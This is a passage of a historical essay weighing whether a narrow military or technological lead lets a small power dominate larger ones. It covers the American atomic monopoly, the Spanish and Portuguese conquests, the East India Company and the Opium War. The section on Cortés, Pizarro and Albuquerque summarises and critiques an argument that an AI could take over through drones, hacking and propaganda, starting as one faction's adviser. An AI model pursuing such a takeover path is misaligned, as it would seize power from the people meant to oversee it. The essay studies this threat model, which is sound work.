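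A country with a smaller economy would have needed plants about as large as America's. If its economy were a tenth the size of America's, it would have had to spend about 4 per cent of its GDP in the peak year, or 20 per cent if its economy were a fiftieth the size. It would also have struggled to absorb a cost overrun. An early estimate put the cost at $148 million, and the final bill was about 15 times that. The United States could cover the overrun and pay for several methods at once in case some failed. A country with a smaller economy might have had to choose one method and stop if it didn't work.

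The bomb also needed an aircraft to carry it. The bomb and the B-29 together cost about $5 billion, more than half of it for the aircraft, although the B-29 had many other uses.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a country can build a revolutionary weapon using only a small share of its economic output. It is much weaker evidence that a company or small state could do the same, because the United States had the world's largest industrial economy to draw on.

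### Why Germany did not try

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German army began studying its military uses the next year. Early in 1942, army officials judged a bomb technically feasible but decided that a major programme to build one would cost too much, take too long and be too likely to fail. They also expected to win the war soon. Germany kept a small reactor project and never started building the plants that a bomb required.

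Germany's output was roughly a quarter of America's, so a programme as large as the Manhattan Project would have taken about 1.6 per cent of its GDP in the peak year. Germany could probably have paid for it, but labour, steel and fuel would have been harder to find, and Allied bombers could have attacked the plants. Its decision not to attempt such a programme was partly a judgement about priorities, but those priorities reflected its weaker economy and greater exposure to attack.

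The United States nearly made the same choice. The senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant at first doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists and money it would take. British research changed their minds. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, had calculated that a bomb would need much less enriched uranium than people had thought. Their figure was too low, and the Germans' estimates were more accurate. British scientists concluded that building a bomb would be very risky for wartime Britain but feasible for the United States or Germany, and they pressed the Americans to act.

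President Roosevelt then approved the programme, apparently without consulting anyone outside a small circle. Wellerstein thinks wider consultation could easily have delayed or prevented it. With a few more months of delay, the war might have ended before the bomb was ready. A rich country could more easily take this gamble, but its wealth did not guarantee that it would.

### Bombs, crews and aircraft

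The American monopoly was much weaker in practice than the phrase suggests. The official figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The higher count comes from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the NRDC, an American environmental group. The NRDC gives year-end totals, whereas the official figures for 1946 to 1948 match mid-year figures in other records, which probably explains much of the difference.

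| Year | Official count of bombs | Official explosive power, in megatons | NRDC count of bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The United States could have used even fewer bombs than these numbers suggest. In April 1947, officials told President Truman that the stockpile was very small and that none of the bombs were assembled. Someone who was there recalled that Truman "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In 1946, technical problems had threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made plutonium for the bombs.

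The military historian Phillip Meilinger (2012), in *Bomber*, describes how long the United States would have needed to prepare an atomic attack. In early 1948, 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. When the Berlin crisis began that March, the only assembly team was in the Pacific preparing for nuclear tests, and training another took six months. It was doubtful whether the United States could have made 20 bombs ready within 30 days.

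Aircraft and trained crews were scarce too. A B-29 had to be modified to carry an atomic bomb, and in early 1948 the Air Force had only enough modified bombers for one group. It had six trained atomic crews that January. By January 1949 it had more than 120 suitable bombers, but Meilinger considers that too few for the missions in the war plans.

The crews were also inaccurate. In a test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, a B-29 dropped an atomic bomb in perfect weather and missed the target ship by more than 500 metres. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1948, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night in bad weather, and the crews' simulated bombs missed by an average of two miles. At Hiroshima, the worst destruction had reached only about a mile from the explosion, so many of the planned targets might have survived misses like those.

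Secrecy made this worse, because for much of the period the people planning an atomic war did not know how many bombs they had. When LeMay asked about the stockpile in 1947, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, replied, "I force myself to forget the numbers involved." The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that officials seldom wrote the total down.

### Plans for a war with the Soviet Union

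In January 1946, when the United States had at most nine atomic bombs, American planners proposed using 196 against 20 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet aircraft production by 90 per cent and steel production by 36 per cent, and they expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the American bombers.

Later plans assumed that Western armies were weak. A 1946 plan listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet allies, against 17 Western divisions. Under Halfmoon, a 1948 plan, Western forces would retreat to the Rhine and then probably leave the continent. American bombers would begin an atomic attack on the fifteenth day. Trojan, an expanded version from early 1949, called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad.

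Rosenberg argued in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the armed forces came to rely on atomic attack with little guidance from the president about when to use it or what it should achieve. General Hoyt Vandenberg had complained of this in 1947. He pointed out that a plan to destroy Soviet industry would be very different from one to destroy the Soviet army or the Communist Party, and that nobody had decided whether the United States would occupy the Soviet Union afterward.

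In October 1948 the defence secretary asked for an assessment of what Trojan's atomic attack would do. A committee with two officers each from the Army, Navy and Air Force reported the following May. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They estimated that the attack would:

- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently;
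- kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million;
- quickly cause a critical shortage of fuel, especially for aircraft;
- fail to make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control.

The committee expected bombing to make most Soviet people more willing to fight. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although it would gradually weaken as fuel and equipment ran out. The Soviet Union had just won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, roughly ten times the deaths the committee predicted.

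The committee thought the bomb was the only way to damage Soviet war production quickly. Its members strongly favoured using it early in a war, because it would make the work of other forces much easier and reduce Western losses. They based their forecast about morale on interviews and studies of Soviet society, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called such forecasts "informed opinions". The committee's estimate covered only the first phase of the attack, about 30 days, and it said the bombing that would follow could make the industrial damage worse. Still, this was a secret assessment by officers who had good reason to understand the weapon, and they did not think 133 bombs would win the war.

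### What Washington wanted and did not get

In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement, and the Soviet Union kept control of Romania and Bulgaria.

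In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with inspections and penalties. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. If the United States had been able to force the Soviet Union to accept, it could have prevented any rival from getting the bomb. The American monopoly on atomic weapons also did not prevent Communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

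It is hard to credit the bomb for the Soviet withdrawal from Iran, although this case looks more like a success. Soviet troops stayed past an agreed deadline in March 1946 and then left that spring. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The withdrawal also had other possible causes, since Iran had offered the Soviet Union an oil agreement and the United States had taken up the dispute at the United Nations.

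The Berlin crisis was the clearest test of the atomic monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and barge routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside Soviet-occupied Germany. The United States sent B-29s to Britain that could not carry atomic bombs, though many people assumed they were carrying them. The crews believed they were on a training exercise, and the first bombers that could carry atomic weapons arrived in July 1949, after the crisis was over. Truman also refused to give the Air Force custody of the bombs because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

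Stalin might have known how weak the threat was, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat spying for the Soviet Union, had worked on atomic policy in Washington until 1948. Whether or not Stalin knew, the blockade continued for ten months after the first of these bombers arrived.

An airlift saved West Berlin. About 300 American and British cargo aircraft brought in more than 5,600 tons of coal, food and other supplies a day, 2.5 million tons in all. The Joint Chiefs had doubted that the airlift could work for long. The Soviet Union reopened the land routes in May 1949. The bomb may have helped by discouraging Soviet forces from shooting down the cargo aircraft, which could have started a war. But the Western powers broke the blockade with aircraft, fuel and crews, resources that come from a broad economic base.

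The bomb may also have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but that is hard to judge because it isn't clear that Stalin wanted to invade. Even if the bomb did prevent an attack, protecting allies is a much smaller achievement than dominating a rival.

### Why the monopoly brought so little

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for forcing concessions. A nuclear attack can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it, and few disputes are important enough to make the threat believable. In earlier work, they examined more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force a concession, and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

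This evidence has limits. Countries may give way before anyone makes a threat, and those concessions don't appear in the data. Matthew Kroenig has found that, in crises between two nuclear-armed states, the one with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Few of the cases behind either finding involve a nuclear monopoly. Still, Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument fits the Berlin blockade well, because the American bombs that could have destroyed Moscow were no use for getting coal into the city.

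The shortage of weapons explains much of American restraint in 1946 and 1947, when the United States could not have come close to carrying out its own war plans. But the shortage was partly the result of American choices. The country built only four bombs in the year to mid-1947, then 43 in the next year and 123 in the year after that. General Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Groves as head of military atomic work, blamed a "lack of urgency" and a reluctance to build designs that were already out of date. The Pacific tests of 1948 then confirmed improved designs that made better use of scarce material. A government set on domination would probably have increased production sooner.

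Truman's reluctance to use the bomb again also helps explain why he made so few threats, though it doesn't show that a bolder president would have got much more from the monopoly. After Nagasaki he ordered that there be no further atomic attacks without his approval, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. But he never ruled it out. In September 1948 he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would not have to use the bomb, but would if necessary.

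The limits of the atomic bomb seem to be the strongest explanation for why the United States could not have dominated the Soviet Union by 1949. Even a perfect attack with 133 bombs would have left the Soviet army able to seize much of Western Europe, so the Soviet Union could inflict terrible harm on America's allies without a bomb of its own. A rival can deter the use of a weapon without matching it, as long as it can hurt the weapon's owner or the owner's allies in some other way.

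When Japan surrendered in 1945, days after the second atomic bomb, it had already lost most of its navy, American ships were blockading it, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The surrender is therefore not clear evidence that the bomb alone was decisive.

### More time or a more ruthless owner

According to official stockpile figures, by 1955 the United States had 2,422 nuclear weapons with a combined power of 2,880 megatons, nearly 700 times as much as in 1949. Many were hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb in 1955, the United States could probably have destroyed it as a functioning state. The United States could then have demanded inspections of every laboratory and threatened to bomb anyone who refused.

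The United States would probably have been weaker in that case than the real figures suggest. The Soviet test led Truman to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War caused a huge increase in military spending. Without those shocks, the stockpile might have grown more slowly. Waiting ten years to build thousands of weapons would also have given rivals that time to build their first.

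Some people wanted the United States to act while its monopoly lasted. In 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and to fight if it refused. In April 1948 Winston Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have its cities destroyed. All three assumed that the American advantage would soon disappear.

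Advocates of a preventive attack had a point about timing, but war planners already knew the problems with it. It would have needed more bombs than the United States had for most of the period, and would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Western Europe and years of fighting. The planners expected a war with the Soviet Union to last three years or more and to need every branch of the armed forces. But the United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and its air force had shrunk from 232 groups during World War II to 52 by August 1946.

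A smaller attack on the Soviet bomb programme would have required knowing where the plants were. LeMay recalled that his crews prepared for Soviet targets using captured German photographs, which covered the country well only as far as Moscow. The main Soviet plutonium plant was in the Urals, more than 1,000 kilometres farther east.

A more ruthless government might have accepted those costs. It could have kept its army mobilised, built bombs faster and bombed Soviet cities year after year without fear of an atomic reply. Harmon and his colleagues expected the Soviet army to weaken as its fuel ran out, so the attacker might eventually have won. But this would have been total war, and a few bombs and a willingness to use them would not have been enough without a large army, a bomber fleet and a strong economy.

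Calls for preventive war grew louder after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The next month the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. Truman had just rejected preventive war in a broadcast, calling it a weapon of dictators. By then the United States had about 300 bombs and could have done much more damage than in 1946, but the Soviet Union was building its own.

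### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. In July 1949, the CIA had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, so even someone who wanted to use the American monopoly before it ended might have planned to wait.

The Soviet economy was only about a third the size of America's and had suffered enormous damage in the war, but a determined government could still afford an atomic programme. If the programme had cost as much as the Manhattan Project, it would have taken about 1.2 per cent of Soviet GDP in the peak year. The true burden was probably heavier. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, most of them in uranium mines. Many of the workers were prisoners.

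Soviet scientists also avoided much of the risk that had put off the Germans, because Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and they copied its design for their first test. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved them one or two years. They still had to build reactors and processing plants, which had accounted for most of the American cost. Soviet engineers also copied the delivery system by taking apart B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Far East during the war and building their own version, the Tu-4.

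The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had many times more bombs than the Soviet Union in 1955. It did not dominate the Soviet Union then either. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, lists later American advances such as the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and observes that the Soviet Union eventually matched them all.

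Other large countries can usually afford a weapon that takes only 0.4 per cent of a rich country's output. The low cost that makes a narrow lead possible therefore also makes the weapon easier to copy, unless the leader can keep the method secret or stop its rivals from building the plants, and the United States did neither.

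## Colonial conquests by economically smaller powers

The United States had the world's largest economy but could not turn its atomic monopoly into dominance. Between 1500 and 1850, by contrast, several European powers conquered countries with much larger economies than their own. Some people who worry about AI takeovers see these conquests as evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can overpower a far larger society.

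### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) bases this argument on three campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, beat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, and added its survivors to his army. An uprising then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and the city fell that August.

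Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, just after Atahualpa had won a civil war. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. He later had Atahualpa killed and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Spain did not complete the conquest until 1572.

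Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing its main ports. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He had no help from plague or civil war.

Kokotajlo thinks European technology was better, but not by enough to explain these victories. He suggests that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience that their opponents lacked. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for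 decades.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the place and its members are quarrelling. An AI might therefore need no new physical technology to take over, only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda. It might start as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge of it. He warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

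His thought experiment leaves out the fact that Cortés's men were strangers, so rival cities could each hope to use them. The 500 warriors would have belonged to some Mexican city, whose neighbours would have had old reasons to distrust them.

### Local allies

Historians have put more weight on those cities. Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that native allies did much of the fighting and that the conquest was far slower and less complete than the legend suggests. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent or less of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Most of the other soldiers came from Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had never subdued, and from other cities that resented Aztec rule. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size. The victory was therefore less surprising than a comparison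 of 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions makes it look.

Kokotajlo counts winning over allies as part of the Spaniards' skill. That is partly fair, since the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico and the Tlaxcalans did not. But the Spaniards could use this skill only because there were divisions to exploit.

Native armies also fought alongside the Spaniards in most later campaigns. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (2024), which draws on Restall, mentions Tlaxcalans who fought for Spain in Guatemala and western Mexico, and 3,000 who went with Cortés to Honduras. In Peru, Atahualpa's enemies gave Pizarro indispensable support. When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first but more than 4,000 later in the siege, and would probably have lost without them.

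Spain took decades to subdue the outlying parts of Mexico. Many people there accepted Spanish sovereignty and paid tribute without thinking of themselves as conquered. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Spain left much of local government to native nobles, partly because it had too few people to replace them.

How much this weakens Kokotajlo's argument depends on what counts as conquest. If conquest means governing a whole territory, the Spanish took generations to achieve it. But after 1521 nobody in central Mexico was strong enough to expel them. For someone worried about AI, the point after which nobody can expel the conqueror may matter more than the point at which the conqueror governs the whole territory.

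### Disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He added a caveat that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". Later he read three long histories of the conquests and withdrew the caveat, writing that his original claims were correct.

The dates partly support him. Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in 1520, months after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and seized the emperor, so it cannot explain that success. It helped Cortés more in the siege of 1521, because by then it had killed the emperor's successor and many of the city's defenders, although it killed his allies too. In Peru an epidemic seems to have come before Pizarro. It probably killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir in the 1520s, which set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro reached him.

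Kokotajlo replied to critics that even if disease had reduced the two empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. This reply assumes that a state's strength falls in proportion to its population, but a state that has lost its ruler, many of its commanders and much of its harvest in one year may be unable to fight at all.

Disease also mattered a great deal after the conquest. Repeated epidemics killed most of the native population of central Mexico over the next century, so each generation had fewer people who could rebel. Kokotajlo seems right that a small force could seize an emperor without help from smallpox, but it is much less clear that Spain could have ruled Mexico for 300 years without it.

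Albuquerque's conquests are Kokotajlo's best evidence against the importance of disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. However, Albuquerque conquered only ports and did not take over whole empires.

### Portuguese ports and Asian empires

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the idea that Europeans were generally better at war. His related paper, *Gunboat Diplomacy*, argues that they had no significant general superiority on land over Asian or African opponents until the late 1700s. They did have an advantage at sea. Their ships carried cannons that could sink an enemy from a distance, had hulls strong enough to withstand the smaller Asian guns, and could sail closer to the wind. A few Portuguese ships could therefore defeat a much larger fleet by staying out of reach. They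 lost much of this advantage near the shore and in rivers, where local forces beat them fairly often.

Asian empires could also have contested the oceans if they had wanted to. In the early 1400s Ming China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, and in the 1590s Japan shipped well over 100,000 soldiers to Korea. But their rulers drew most of their income from land and seldom cared who controlled distant shipping lanes. A ruler of Gujarat, in western India, dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs". The Mughals, who ruled most of India in the 1600s, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy. Sharman concludes that Europeans won control of the Eastern seas largely because Asian empires did not contest it.

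Portugal is a poor precedent for a race between great powers because Albuquerque's strongest potential opponents did not think his success threatened them, whereas the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as vital to their security.

The Portuguese used their ships to run what amounted to a protection racket. Merchants in the Indian Ocean had to buy a pass, and the Portuguese could seize or sink any ship without one. They had too few ships to enforce this everywhere, but the spice trade was still lucrative, and in 1518 it brought the king more revenue than all of Portugal did.

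Inland, the Portuguese and other early colonisers had to be much more cautious, because a governor who made an enemy of the empire behind his port risked losing the port. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and especially to the Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states.

### How large the economies were

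Comparing these economies takes some guesswork, because no government of the time measured its GDP. The best-known estimates are by the economist Angus Maddison, and the Maddison Project has continued to revise them. *Indian GDP, 1600-1871* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2010) gives more detailed estimates for India and compares them with British ones. The table uses Maddison's original figures, except for 1751, where it uses Broadberry and Gupta's and assumes that Great Britain had about 7.4 million people. All amounts are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and over time.

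| Country and year | Population (millions) | Output per person | Total output (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1500 | 1.0 | $606 | $0.6 |
| Spain, 1500 | 6.8 | $661 | $4.5 |
| Mexico, 1500 | 7.5 | $425 | $3.2 |
| India, 1500 | 110 | $550 | $61 |
| United Kingdom, 1700 | 8.6 | $1,250 | $11 |
| India, 1700 | 165 | $550 | $91 |
| Great Britain, 1751 | 7.4 | $1,678 | $12 |
| India, 1751 | 190 | $661 | $126 |
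| United Kingdom, 1820 | 21 | $1,706 | $36 |
| China, 1820 | 381 | $600 | $229 |

Portugal's economy was about a hundredth the size of India's when Portuguese ships first arrived there. In 1751, shortly before the British conquests began, India's economy was about ten times the size of Britain's. Spain is a weaker example of a small economy defeating a large one, because Maddison's figures make its economy larger than Mexico's. Some historians think Mexico had 25 million people, however, which would make Mexico's economy the larger one. Either way, Cortés had only a tiny share of Spain's resources.

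Maddison's figures for Asia are particularly rough. He gives India the same output per person in 1500, 1600 and 1700, and China the same from 1500 to 1820, so the figures are closer to a judgement that both countries stagnated than to measurements.

Broadberry and Gupta estimated India's farm output mainly from population and wages, and its industrial output from cloth consumption and exports. They use a population of 142 million for 1600. Three other methods, based on farmland, land taxes and army size, give 140 to 150 million. Their income estimates are less certain. In 2010 they put Indian output per person in 1600 at 71 per cent of the British level, but *India and the great divergence* (Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, 2015) lowered this to just over 60 per cent. If the 1751 figure is too high by the same proportion, India's economy that year was still nearly nine times as large as Britain's.

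Broadberry, Guan and Li cite a margin of error for China's population of about 10 per cent either way in 1393, falling to 6 per cent by the mid-1800s. These margins come from a historian's judgement, not a statistical test. None of these errors is large enough to change which economy ranks as bigger in the comparisons with India and China.

Total output still exaggerates the larger countries' advantage, because output that people need to survive can't be spent on war. Broadberry and Gupta put bare subsistence at about $400 per person. If everything above that level counts as surplus, India's surplus in 1751 was about $50 billion and Britain's about $9.5 billion, a ratio of about five to one, compared with ten to one for total output. In 1820 China's total output was more than six times the United Kingdom's, but its surplus was less than three times as large. Michael Beckley's measure of net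 power gives weight to output per person for a similar reason.

These surpluses are much less certain than the totals. If China's output per person in 1820 was 10 per cent lower than Maddison thought, its surplus was 30 per cent lower. The figures also don't measure how much of the surplus a government could collect. By 1751 no single government could have collected India's, because the Mughal Empire had broken up into rival states.

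### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company was a trading company with its own soldiers and the legal right to wage war in Asia. It fought the Mughal Empire in 1686, when the empire was still strong, and lost. The emperor let it resume trading in 1690 after it begged his pardon and paid a fine. Seventy years later it conquered one of the richest parts of India.

By then its opponent was much smaller. Bengal and the neighbouring province of Bihar had perhaps 25 million people under a nearly independent ruler, the nawab. If they produced as much per person as the rest of India, their output was about $17 billion, compared with Britain's $12 billion.

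In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta, and the Company sent Robert Clive from Madras to retake it. Clive soon found allies among the nawab's subjects. The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, feared Siraj-ud-Daulah would take their money, and they joined a plot to replace him with Mir Jafar, one of his commanders. Indian bankers also lent the Company money, and most of its soldiers were Indians it had trained to fight in the European way.

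The armies met at Plassey in June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. The Company lost about 20 men. Discipline and good artillery helped, but Clive could hardly have expected to win without knowing that many of his opponents would stand aside.

Mir Jafar became nawab and promised more than £2 million to the Company and others who had suffered losses at Calcutta. The Company also gained income from land near the city. It used this money to hire more soldiers, and in 1764 about 7,000 of them defeated a combined army of perhaps 40,000 at Buxar. The battle was much harder than Plassey, and the losers included the Mughal emperor.

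In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and part of Orissa. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The Company could use the nawabs' existing officials and records, so it did not have to invent a tax system.

The East India Company used tax revenue from India to pay for armies, which conquered more territory to tax. The Company had about 18,000 soldiers in India in 1763, 115,000 in 1782 and 155,000 in 1805. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. It defeated the southern state of Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas, its last major rivals, in 1818.

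The East India Company's conquests in India took six decades and nearly failed several times. In 1769 the ruler of Mysore marched to the edge of Madras and made the Company accept his terms, and ten years later a Maratha army forced one of the Company's columns to surrender. Famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes. By 1773 the Company was so short of money that it needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government.

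The East India Company's rise suggests that even if lasting power needs a broad economy, a conqueror can acquire one as it expands. Its original advantages were narrow: some well-drilled infantry, good field guns, control of the sea and a reputation for repaying loans. These were enough to win Bengal, whose taxes then paid for most of the Company's later expansion.

A modern conqueror might find it harder to extract wealth from conquered territory. Bengal's wealth came mostly from farmland, which kept producing under new rulers, and taxes on it were easy to collect. An advanced economy depends on skilled people who can flee or refuse to work, and on imported parts that stop arriving in a war.

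Between 1751 and 1801, a British company went from holding a few trading posts to being the strongest power in India, with little sign of this in British economic growth. On Broadberry and Gupta's figures, British output per person grew by only about 0.5 per cent a year over the period. Total output grew by about 1.2 per cent a year, mostly because the population was rising.

### The First Opium War

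Britain forced the Chinese government to make concessions without conquering China. European merchants wanted Chinese tea and silk, but the Chinese bought little in return, so silver flowed from Europe to China. The British balanced the trade by selling opium from India. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China, banned the drug. In 1839 it destroyed a large stock of opium, and Britain sent a fleet the next year.

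China had perhaps 800,000 soldiers on paper. Britain used about 19,000 soldiers and sailors by the end of the war, and more than half of the soldiers were Indian. Britain got both the opium and much of its army from the parts of India it had conquered.

Sharman points out that the Portuguese in the 1500s and the Dutch in the 1600s won most of their naval battles with China but gained no significant trade concessions. Steam power later made a large difference. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship built for the East India Company, could enter shallow water and move against wind and current, so the Chinese lost the advantage that rivers and coasts had given them.

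In July 1842 British forces went up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. Beijing depended on grain shipped north along the canal. A month later, with British ships outside Nanjing, the Qing signed a treaty that opened five ports, gave Hong Kong to Britain and promised it 21 million silver dollars.

Britain had attacked a vulnerable point, the capital's food supply, without having to defeat most of the Chinese army. On Maddison's figures, China's economy was still about four times as large as the United Kingdom's in 1850, but its size gave little protection once an enemy could cut off that supply. This is probably the closest historical match to the idea that a country can use one superior technology to coerce a much larger one.

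Britain's limited demands also helped. The treaty humiliated the Qing but left them in power, where they remained until 1912, and opening five ports to British trade was safer than risking a famine in Beijing. If Britain had demanded the throne, the Qing would have had every reason to keep fighting, and 19,000 men could not have occupied a country of about 400 million people. The trade concessions did not satisfy British merchants for long, and Britain, allied with France, fought a second war from 1856 to 1860 to get more.

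Britain used gunboats to extract concessions much more effectively than the United States used atomic bombs in the 1940s. A fleet could take a port, hold it and return it in exchange for a signed agreement, so the threat was easy to believe and the loser had something to gain by giving in.

### Why Europeans led in gunpowder warfare

Europeans conquered 84 per cent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, according to *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with the economic historian Philip Hoffman. In 1800, before railways, steamships and modern rifles, they controlled only about 35 per cent of the world's land. Hoffman's theory tries to explain how they got ahead in the first place.

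In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". He includes armed ships and forts that could resist artillery in the term. The Chinese invented gunpowder and armies across Asia used it, but Europeans improved it fastest. To explain why, he treats war as a tournament in which rulers spend money for a chance to win a prize, such as territory or glory.

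Suppose two rulers can compete for a prize worth P. Taking part costs each of them a fixed amount, b, for things like a navy and a tax system. They then choose how many military resources to use, z₁ and z₂. Each unit costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, including the political trouble of raising taxes. The first ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources, so his expected gain is

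P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If both choose as well as they can, they use P/(c₁ + c₂) units in total, and the first ruler's expected gain becomes

P × (c₂/(c₁ + c₂))² − b

A ruler who expects to lose by taking part stays out, and there is no war.

For example, let the prize be worth 100 and the fixed cost be 15. If each unit costs both rulers 1, they use 50 units in total and each expects to gain 10, so they fight. If the second ruler's units cost 3 instead, he would expect to lose about 9 by fighting, so he gives in. If units cost both rulers 3, they fight but use only about 17 units.

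Hoffman assumes that armies learn by fighting, so rulers who use more resources find more improvements. Progress is fastest where rulers are evenly matched, can raise money easily, spend it on gunpowder weapons, and can copy one another's improvements. Hoffman thinks western Europe met all these conditions for centuries. China was so much larger than most of its neighbours that few would challenge it, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early cannons were little use. Indian rulers fought often in the 1700s but struggled to raise taxes.

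By Hoffman's estimates, people in England paid about 180 grams of silver each in taxes in 1776, while people in China paid about eight. England had roughly a fortieth as many people as China and a much smaller economy, but its government collected about half as much silver in total, which it could use to fund wars.

Sharman objects that the armies that fought in Europe were very unlike the forces that went overseas. European kings learned to manage tens of thousands of musketeers and pikemen, whereas Cortés had a few hundred adventurers and relied on Tlaxcalan allies. This is a good argument against using Hoffman's model to explain the conquest of Mexico or Peru. The model works better for ships and forts, which Europeans did take overseas, and for India after 1750, when the East India Company could afford large armies.

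If Hoffman is right, Europe's lead in weapons looked narrow from outside but took centuries of costly wars to build. It was also hard to copy quickly, because a rival could buy cannons but needed years to build a tax system that would pay for them.

### Expeditions that failed

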